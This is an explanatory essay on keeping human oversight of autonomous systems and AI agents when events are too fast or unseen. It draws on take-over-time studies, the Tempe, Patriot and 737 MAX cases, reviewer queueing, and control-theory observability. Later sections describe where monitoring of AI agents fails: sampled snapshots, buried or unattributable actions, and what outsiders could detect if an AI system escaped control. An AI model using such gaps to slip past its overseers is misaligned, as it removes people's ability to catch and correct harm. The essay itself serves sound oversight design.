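# Human oversight of autonomous systems when events are too fast or cannot be directly observed

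## What human oversight of an autonomous system requires

Human oversight means that a person watches an autonomous system and steps in when it is about to cause harm. An autonomous system is one that chooses and carries out actions without further human input once someone has started it. Oversight is harder when the system acts quickly or out of sight. A farm worker walking beside a fruit-picking robot can see its arm and reach a button on its side that cuts the power. The robot moves at walking pace, so if the arm swings towards a colleague, the worker has a moment to press the button. An office worker might instead oversee an AI agent, an autonomous system that runs on an AI model and acts through software tools such as a browser or a command line. If the agent changes records on rented computers in another country once a second, and the worker sees a line of summary every few minutes,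 a change that deletes something valuable will take effect before the summary appears. Spending ten seconds checking each change would take the worker ten hours for every hour of the agent's work.

The two workers have the same formal duty. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately observing a system's operation and output and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, the office worker may be achieving almost nothing, even with a job description, a screen and a stop button. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious way for oversight to fail. The organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

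### Supervisory control, and people in and on the loop

Engineers worked out the basic arrangement for human oversight long before AI agents existed. In supervisory control, a term that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to establish, a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. In this loop, the machine senses the state of something, compares it with a target, acts, and senses again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Some supervised machines run on their own until the supervisor changes something, while others carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next.

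Supervisory control, which gives the fast work to the machine and the slow work to a person, suits remote machines well. A person who steers an underwater vehicle over a slow link will overcorrect, because each picture is out of date when it arrives. If the vehicle keeps itself level and the person only chooses where it goes, the delay slows the work but does little other harm. This approach relies on the easily missed assumption that errors needing human attention will also be slow and will show up in the information the machine sends back.

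The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" grew out of this tradition. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two roles causally rather than spatially, by whether the system would still produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. They point to an older scale of automation levels on which one step separates a computer that acts if a human approves from a computer that allows a human a limited time to veto. On that scale, this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind because the human's silence blocks the action in the first case and permits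 it in the second.

One car can contain several of these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, the vehicle asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no real-time role. The driver may still be able to adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand, a form of influence Baum and Laux call anticipatory.

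*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the whole image of a human "in the loop". It traces the loop to a diagram by Sheridan and his co-workers, in which a real circuit of sensors and motors extends to include a human operator. Software that scores loan applications has no such circuit, so a reader who is told that a human is "in the loop" there learns little about who decides what. The objection to the image is fair, but it has less force against the causal question, which someone can ask about a loan-scoring program or an AI agent as easily as about a robot arm.

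Speed affects gates and switches differently. A gate makes the system wait for a person to approve each action, although the person may do so with little thought. A switch lets the system continue at its own pace, so the person has to keep up with it to stop it in time. Poor information weakens both kinds of oversight. For example, a person can follow the approval procedure correctly and still allow a harmful action because its description was misleading.

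### What human-centred autonomy asks of designers

Human-centred autonomy means designing an autonomous system around what people need in order to understand it, direct it and answer for it. The US Department of Defense expected people who operated one unmanned vehicle to become supervisors of several, and for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013), Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems about what those supervisors would need. They reasoned that the vehicles would improve greatly, while the supervisors would still have limited attention, the same memory and a slow, step-by-step way of solving problems. Designers therefore have to fit the rest of the system to these human limits. More automation does not automatically help, because when one program monitors another, the supervisor has to monitor both.

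Cook and Smallman already saw signs of strain in the supervision of unmanned aircraft. The US Air Force's three largest types of unmanned aircraft together had 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with an average of 3.03 for the whole fleet. This difference doesn't establish supervision as the cause, because the aircraft also differed from the rest of the fleet in many other ways. But Cook and Smallman cite an analysis that implicated human factors in most unmanned-aircraft mishaps between 1994 and 2003.

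Developers use the label "human-centred" more loosely than this. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 projects on AI, robotics and autonomous technology, in fields from healthcare to quarrying. Many project teams assumed that a technology was human-centred if it affected people directly. One team trained a neural network to predict how a driver would take back control of a car, and called the result a human-centred framework. The team had studied the driver's interaction with the system and involved users in the evaluation. Preston and colleagues welcome this but do not think it sufficient. They want designers to examine the whole setting: the tasks, staffing, training, workload and other equipment. Only one of the 22 projects, on AI for an ambulance service, applied a method for doing so. The omission has practical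 consequences for supervisors. For example, Preston and colleagues describe supervisors of automated ships who have moved ashore to oversee several vessels at once, and who risk losing their skills, their grasp of the situation and their sense of having a part in the work.

For the design of the machine itself, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out three requirements. They wrote about robots and people working as a team, so each requirement runs in both directions, but the half that concerns oversight is simple enough:

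- *Observability*: the system makes the relevant facts about its own state, and about the task and its surroundings, available to the people who work with it, in a form they can interpret. (Control engineers also give this word a mathematical definition.)
- *Predictability*: the system behaves regularly enough for people to rely on their expectations of it when they plan their own actions.
- *Directability*: people can change what the system does, by command, by guidance or by supplying information such as a warning.

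Johnson and colleagues illustrate all three with an earlier field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also could not tell why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns the same ideas into requirements that engineers can write into a specification. Its version of directability is the most demanding. Because people remain accountable for how a system performs, they must be able to stop a process, change its course, move it between levels of autonomy, or override it and take manual control. The guide treats predictability as observability extended into the future, so the system shows its planned next actions and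 where its present course will lead. This helps when events are fast, because a supervisor who sees an action coming may be able to block it before it starts.

Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for enough of each quality to support the work, and warn that too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. A supervisor who is shown every one of an agent's 3,600 actions an hour may still not understand what the agent is doing.

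### Situation awareness

The supervisor needs situation awareness. In the standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, this has three levels: a person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's storage, and its supervisor perceives that it has deleted 400 files. Knowing only that number gives the supervisor no reason to act. The supervisor also has to understand that these were the only copies of last year's accounts, and project that the agent will move on to this year's folder.

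Observability supports the first two levels, and predictability supports the third. None of the levels provides directability, because a person can understand a situation perfectly and still be unable to change it.

Awareness also decays when a person has nothing to do but watch. Gaube and colleagues treat awareness as a precondition for any safe handover, in which a human takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. A driver who has stopped paying attention to the road will lack that awareness when the car hands over control. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person supervising an AI agent must keep an accurate mental picture of a large and mixed stream of information while the agent runs, which is often more than users can keep up with. Under that load, people fall back on mental shortcuts and grow complacent about a system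 that has behaved well so far.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Besides design requirements for the machine, human oversight requires a person who can actually reduce a risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four are met.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. A button that does not work gives the overseer no causal power, and neither does a right to object that the organisation routinely ignores.

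*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation. The overseer has to know that a risk is present, which action would reduce it, and what other effects that action would have.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. An overseer can lose it through exhaustion, alcohol or tedious work. Watching a fleet of driverless cars, for example, may be too dull for any ordinary person to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflex, such as hitting a stop button when a robot is about to injure someone, as a self-controlled decision.

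*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. A bigoted overseer of the admissions software could do harm by overriding it. Milder conflicts of interest also matter. For example, an overseer who must write a report after every override may stop overriding to avoid the paperwork.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so in their terms an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, an overseer who had no way to affect an outcome, or no way to know about it, was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if their contract says otherwise. How much power or knowledge counts as "sufficient" varies with the setting, and Sterz and colleagues set no threshold.

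### Too fast, out of sight, or both

Actions that finish too quickly and actions that nobody can see undermine different conditions for oversight. Extreme speed removes the overseer's causal power, but Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a matter of degree. An overseer with a few seconds to answer a warning may first lose epistemic access, because there is no time to work out what the warning means. The overseer also loses the power to act only in extreme cases, such as when an override is available for a split second. Clearer displays and better training may restore much of what haste takes away from an overseer with seconds to spare, but they don't help when the time between the first sign of harm and the last moment for preventing it is shorter than any human response.

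An overseer who cannot observe events mainly lacks the information needed to judge whether to intervene. The stop button works and there may be hours in which to press it, but the overseer sees no reason to. Distance can cause this, and so can the number of agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and so has to choose which ones to watch. An action can also be visible while its purpose is unclear, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists people's limited understanding of how agents reach decisions among the obstacles to overseeing them.

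If an overseer with complete and instant knowledge could have prevented the harm, the problem was that events could not be observed. If the harm would have happened even with that knowledge, the problem was that events moved too fast.

Everyday machines show how speed and visibility affect oversight. A robot lawnmower that creeps towards a flower bed while its owner sits on the terrace is easy to oversee because it is slow and visible. A car that brakes hard for a shadow is also visible, but it acts too fast for the driver to prevent the jolt. A heating controller that runs the boiler at full power for three weeks in an empty holiday home is slow but hidden. The owner could turn it off by phone on any of those days, but doesn't know about the problem until the bill arrives.

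Some events are both too fast to stop and unseen by the person responsible. Suppose the software that sets prices for a small online shop misreads a competitor's price at three in the morning and cuts an item to one penny. Another program buys the item within a second, and the software keeps selling at that price for hours, until dawn. The owner finds out at breakfast. She could not have stopped the first sale even if she had been watching, but she missed the chance to stop the later ones because she didn't know about them. A single alarm at one minute past three could have let her prevent most of them.

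## When events are too fast: the time a person needs and the time there is

An event is too fast for human oversight when the time needed to prevent it is longer than the time available. The *time available* runs from the first detectable sign of harm to the last moment at which anyone can still prevent it. The *time needed* has five parts:

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system response

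A person notices a sign, works out what it means, chooses what to do and then does it, for example by moving a foot to a brake pedal. The equipment then takes time to respond, as a car does not stop the moment its driver touches the brake.

Suppose a worker oversees a machine that fills a tank, and a warning light comes on 20 seconds before the tank overflows. The worker takes 4 seconds to notice the light, 6 to work out what it means, 3 to decide to shut the valve and 2 to reach the switch. The valve takes 8 seconds to close. That makes 23 seconds, so the tank overflows even though the worker has made no mistake. A valve that closed in 3 seconds would bring the total down to 18. If the sensor were lower in the tank, the light might come on 40 seconds before the overflow, which would leave enough time even with the slower valve. Whether an event is too fast therefore depends on how quickly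 the person and the equipment can respond and how early the warning comes, as well as on the event itself.

Drawing on earlier work, Liu and Xu (2025) similarly describe human control in *Human-controllable AI* as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time. They also write that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems operate faster than people can react. This is too sweeping, because one system can produce both fast and slow events. A delivery robot may correct a slipping wheel in milliseconds and then spend ten minutes driving to the wrong address.

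### How long people take

People respond fastest to a signal that they expect and that calls for only one reply. Someone waiting to press a key when a light comes on usually takes about a quarter of a second. Braking takes longer, even when the signal is obvious. In an experiment cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), people who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds.

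Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants, on how long drivers take to regain control from an automated car. Nearly all took place in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure how long the driver then takes to brake, steer or press a button. This take-over time covers the first four parts of the time needed but leaves out the car's own response.

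The experiments yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more widely than these averages did.

The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. An earlier review, described by Zhang and colleagues, found the same pattern over shorter periods. Drivers with 3 seconds before the car reached its limit took 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. People who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Measured take-over times therefore reflect how quickly drivers chose to respond as well as how quickly they could, and designers should not treat 2.72 seconds as a physical limit.

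Drivers who were holding a device such as a phone took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Related work by some of the same researchers suggests that this is because moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than perceiving the alarm and thinking about it. Drivers who had already taken over once were about a second faster the next time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, although this result comes from five or fewer studies. Drivers' age had no clear effect.

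The average take-over time is a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. If a car gave its drivers exactly that long, a large minority would be late. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, and few experiments could include a driver who had fallen asleep. Most participants took over several times, so they had practice that an ordinary driver would lack. But a driver in a simulator is in no danger and may feel less urgency than one on a real road.

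Some drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. Two of the earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and that 10 seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to set a safe figure from their own data. They recommend sensors with a longer range, so that drivers have more time.

Driving experiments are less informative about supervisors who have to read and interpret information. A driver who sees a stationary lorry understands the problem at once, but a person who reviews an AI agent's request to change a database may need minutes to understand it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented example from air traffic control. A program recommends a new landing order after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly,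 and the controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. The person and the program each go through their own cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different rates. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, or keeps changing, it is of no use to the controller. Larwood and colleagues expect some controllers to ignore the program and others to follow it without understanding it. Controllers who follow it this way save time but no longer check its recommendations.

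### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

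| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelled at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
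| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object, partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Travelled at 39 mph | Began to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

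The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers also had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators for that situation.

The NTSB asked whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The car was still leaving a bend when its radar first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, which gave the operator a clear view ahead. It needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. The NTSB calculated that the operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. This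 slightly understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The lower end of that range leaves little time. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, take-over times in the most urgent situations averaged 2.25 seconds. But most of those drivers could take their attention off the road, and all of them had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. That should have made them quicker, so "probably" seems the right word.

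The operator looked up too late to prevent the crash. She had about one second left, and the car needed more than two seconds to stop. She began to steer about a second later, which is quick by the standards of the driving experiments. She ran out of time because she had been looking down for five seconds, not because she reacted slowly. The car's alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late to help.

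The alert came so late because Uber's engineers had designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. They worried that it would otherwise brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, not just to reduce the speed of the impact.

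The car also came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking would have started at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

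A warning 2.5 seconds before impact would have left a human driver only about 0.4 seconds to react before the car needed full braking to stop in time. The automatic brakes could start more than a second later and still prevent most of the simulated collisions, because they did not have to wait for a person. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. After the crash, Uber also resolved the radar and braking conflicts and left Volvo's systems on.

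The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, rarely checked its operators' behaviour and done too little to prevent complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee from each car. The operator was not paying attention while there was still time for a person to act, and after that the design left almost nothing to protect the pedestrian.

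### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a highly automated US air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootings to a mix of human and machine failures.

Patriot crews worked under severe time pressure. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 3 to 4 minutes for another. A crew has less time than that, because it must first detect the missile and then destroy it before it lands. According to the slides, failing to fire at a real missile could result in thousands of deaths, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. A crew that is unsure what it is looking at therefore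 has a strong reason to fire.

A friendly aircraft imposes no such deadline, but a crew that mistakes one for a missile has to decide as quickly as if the missile were real. Better identification would remove that deadline, which faster reactions could not do.

The main official review came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. The full report is classified, but the panel published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the summary found that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy, which likely played a role in the shootings, and that their crews should have had more say in choosing targets. It also found that the equipment for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the problem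 was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it.

Training made matters worse. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot units had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had faded.

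These findings include no timeline like the one for Tempe, so it is unclear whether either crew had enough time to recognise its mistake. They do show that the crews had poor information and had lost some of the skill needed to interpret it, and both problems make a mistake slower to recognise. Giving a crew more say over targets would not solve this by itself if its display stayed misleading.

### Too many events for the people available

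A supervisor can also run out of time because there are too many events, even if none of them is fast. The standard measure of this load is utilisation, the share of the reviewers' working time that the reviews take up:

utilisation = (arrivals per hour × hours per review) ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents and each takes 30 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000 actions an hour. The company sends 1% of them to human reviewers, and each review takes 3 minutes. Every hour, the reviewers receive 60 cases, or 3 hours of work.

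Three reviewers would have a utilisation of 100%, and the queue would grow. Cases arrive at uneven intervals, so the reviewers would sometimes be idle, and they would have no spare capacity later to make up the lost time. Four reviewers would have a utilisation of 75% and could clear the queue after a busy spell.

The table shows how long a case would take on average. The times come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around 3 minutes.

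| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 75% | About 1.5 minutes | About 4.5 minutes |
| 5 | 60% | About 20 seconds | About 3.4 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | About 6 seconds | About 3.1 minutes |

Adding reviewers shortens the wait for a review, but each review still takes 3 minutes on average. If an agent's action causes irreversible harm within one minute, hiring more reviewers will not enable anyone to stop it once it has begun. Preventing that harm requires an earlier warning, a quicker response or a safeguard that does not depend on a person.

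When there are too many cases, reviewers can be too late to stop even slow events. With only two reviewers, the company could handle 40 cases an hour, so the backlog would grow by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait about four hours. If a harmful change could be reversed only within an hour, the reviewers would miss the deadline, even though the review itself takes 3 minutes.

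Averages also don't show bursts. If a shared fault made all 200 agents send a case at once, four reviewers would need two and a half hours to clear the cases. Market crashes combine the two problems, because automated traders can place very large numbers of orders in a very short time.

The company could require reviewers to approve the selected actions before the agents take them, so that a long queue would only delay the agents' work. This works when the action can wait. Deleting a file can usually wait four hours, but a car on the road cannot wait for someone to decide whether the object ahead is a pedestrian.

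The company might instead try to review everything. At 3 minutes each, 6,000 actions an hour would keep 300 people busy without a break, and the company would need 400, or two for every agent, to bring utilisation down to 75%. It is therefore hard for the company to avoid selecting which actions to review, and any harmful action it does not select will never reach the queue.

### When events are slow and rare

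When utilisation is very low, the difficulty is instead that the person may no longer be paying attention when a case arrives. Someone who receives one 3-minute case in a 40-hour week is busy about 0.1% of the time. The formula suggests that this person has ample capacity, but it does not account for attention.

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, call this the control-room problem, after its long history in nuclear and chemical plants. Operators struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods. When something goes wrong, they have to step in suddenly, without the understanding or practice that regular work would have given them. The paper cites the psychologist James Reason, who remarked that experts trying to design a job badly suited to the human mind might have come up with something similar.

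Alexander and colleagues say that pilots and air traffic controllers largely avoid the problem because their work keeps them involved. They expect supervisors of unmanned aircraft to be more like plant operators. Engineers who rely on a person as a safeguard should therefore have to show that the person will act reliably. Alexander and colleagues say that people often skip this step when discussing autonomous systems. They hope for new ways of working that keep people continuously involved, which would preserve their skills and keep them awake.

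A job that is usually quiet can still require a fast response. The operator in Tempe had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. On her last trip, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when she needed to respond within 2 to 4 seconds.

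## When events cannot be directly observed

An overseer who has time to act but cannot see what is happening needs better signals. Control engineers have an exact test for whether a set of signals is good enough.

### Observability in control theory

Control engineers describe a system by its state and its outputs. The state is the set of numbers that determines what the system will do next, and the outputs are the numbers that someone outside can measure. A system is observable if an observer who knows how it works can recover its state by watching its outputs for a limited time.

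Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track at a steady speed. Its owner can measure its position once a second but has no speedometer. The state has two variables, which change like this:

new position = old position + velocity

new velocity = old velocity

The first reading is 10 metres, which gives no information about the velocity. The second, one second later, is 13 metres, so the cart's velocity is 3 metres per second. The owner never measured the velocity, but could work it out because it affects the position.

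Now suppose the cart is parked, and the second variable is the temperature of its battery:

new position = old position

new temperature = old temperature

The owner reads a position of 10 metres every second, whether the battery is at 20 degrees or 90. Because the temperature never affects the position, the owner would learn no more about the temperature from a year of position readings than from a minute of them, and so needs a thermometer.

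Engineers can use a rank test to settle the question before taking any readings. Each reading is a weighted sum of the state's starting values, and its weights form a row. The moving cart's first reading is 1 × position + 0 × velocity, and its second is 1 × position + 1 × velocity. The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of earlier rows. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of variables in the state.

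| State | Weights in first reading | Weights in second reading | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Position and temperature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

In matrix notation, A holds the rules that update the state and C picks out what the observer measures. For a state with n variables, the rows are C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹. For the moving cart, C is (1 0) and A has the rows (1 1) and (0 1), so CA is (1 1). For the parked cart, C is the same but A has the rows (1 0) and (0 1), so CA is (1 0) again. Every row after the first n is a combination of those n, so watching the parked cart for longer cannot help.

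The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but in practice observability is a matter of degree. If each position reading could be wrong by up to 1 metre, readings of 10 and 13 taken one second apart would only place the velocity between 1 and 5 metres per second. Readings of 10 and 40 taken ten seconds apart would narrow it to between 2.8 and 3.2. An overseer can often gain accuracy by waiting, but a ten-second wait is no use if the cart will reach the end of the track in five.

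The observer must also know the rules by which the state changes. Nobody can write down such rules for an AI agent, so engineers cannot simply run the rank test on one. The test still helps explain why some monitoring fails no matter how long it continues. The overseer is measuring something that the dangerous quantity does not affect, or affects too late. For example, an overheated battery may not affect the cart's motion until it catches fire and stops the cart.

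### Five reasons an overseer cannot see an event

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to manage customers' bookings, and an employee asks it to cancel Friday's duplicates. The agent misreads this as all of Friday's bookings and lists them in its working memory. At this point the mistake is *hidden inside the system*. The employee could infer it from the first few cancellations, much as the cart's owner inferred the velocity, but by then some customers would have lost their seats. If the agent had to display its list before cancelling anything, the employee could catch the mistake in time.

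Other actions leave no trace unless something records them. If the agent opens a file of passport numbers that it did not need, the file does not change. An investigator who arrives an hour later cannot tell which files the agent read, however long they study them. Before the event, the agency has to set up a record of who opens each file.

The agent may also set off events on another organisation's computers. For example, it changes a room reservation on a hotel's website, and the hotel's software passes the change to a taxi company, which cancels the customer's car. The agency can see the request it sent and the confirmation it received, but not what followed. Such events are also harder to repair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that one system may allow an action to be undone after another has already sent a message because of it.

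*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines what outsiders could detect if an AI system escaped human control. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it concludes that outsiders cannot access many of the most revealing traces, such as a provider's internal records of a model's activity. They can see even less when an agent runs on its owner's machine instead of a cloud provider's. The paper rates the feasibility of detecting an agent's unexpected outside connections as low for outsiders but high for a monitor given access by regulators. Nobody has yet tested these expert judgements against a confirmed loss of control.

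Even a complete record may not help if the event is *buried among similar events*. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 cancellations in a month, and one of them is wrong but looks like all the others in the log. An employee who checks 200 at random has a 2% chance of including it, and would have to check 5,000 for a 50% chance. The employee would do better to look for something that sets the wrong cancellation apart, such as a customer who made another payment the day before.

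Finally, an event may be *visible but impossible to attribute*. If the agent, two other programs and three employees share one login, the log shows each cancellation under the same name. The manager knows what happened but not which program to stop. The detection delay therefore continues, because it ends only when someone able to respond knows which system acted. Timing may offer a clue, since no employee makes 40 changes a second, but Bollinger and colleagues give this kind of evidence a low value because it is easy to mimic. Separate logins would solve the problem within the agency, although they would not show an outsider who owns the agent.

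### How snapshots miss short events

Many overseers receive snapshots at regular intervals instead of a continuous picture. Suppose the travel agency's agent accidentally makes a private folder public and corrects the mistake 0.2 seconds later. A program that checks the folder's settings once a minute will catch this only if the check falls within those 0.2 seconds. If the mistake is equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance is:

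0.2 seconds ÷ 60 seconds = 1 in 300

If the agent kept making the same mistake at random times, it would have to make it 208 times before the chance of catching it at least once passed 50%. Checking once a second would raise the chance of catching a single mistake to 1 in 5. To be sure of catching it, the program would have to check at least every 0.2 seconds, or 432,000 times a day instead of 1,440.

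Regular checks can miss a scheduled event every time. If a folder opened briefly at 30 seconds past each minute, and a program checked it on the minute, the program would never find it open.

Snapshots work much better when the effect lasts. If the agent deletes the folder, the next check, on average 30 seconds later, will show that it is gone. An overseer who relies on snapshots therefore needs to know which harmful events have visible effects that don't last. For those events, the agency can set the storage software to record each change when it happens, however brief it is.

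### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing everyone on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. On both flights, false sensor readings caused an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

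The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, explains how MCAS worked. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air), and MCAS was meant to correct this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Two full movements without correction were enough to take the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

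Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out of the manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal flight, and that an existing procedure would deal with any failure.

The pilots also got little help from the cockpit. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a warning when the sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final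 Committee Report*, Boeing also rejected a light to indicate MCAS.

The false reading did produce several other warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does before a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The only direct sign of MCAS was that a wheel beside the pilots, which moves with the stabiliser, turned. KNKT thought the noise of the shaking column could have kept the pilots from hearing the wheel.

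When Boeing assessed the hazard, it followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within 3 seconds to a change in flight condition. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have triggered it. The test pilots therefore faced a falling nose without the shaking column and conflicting messages. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once could affect a pilot's response.

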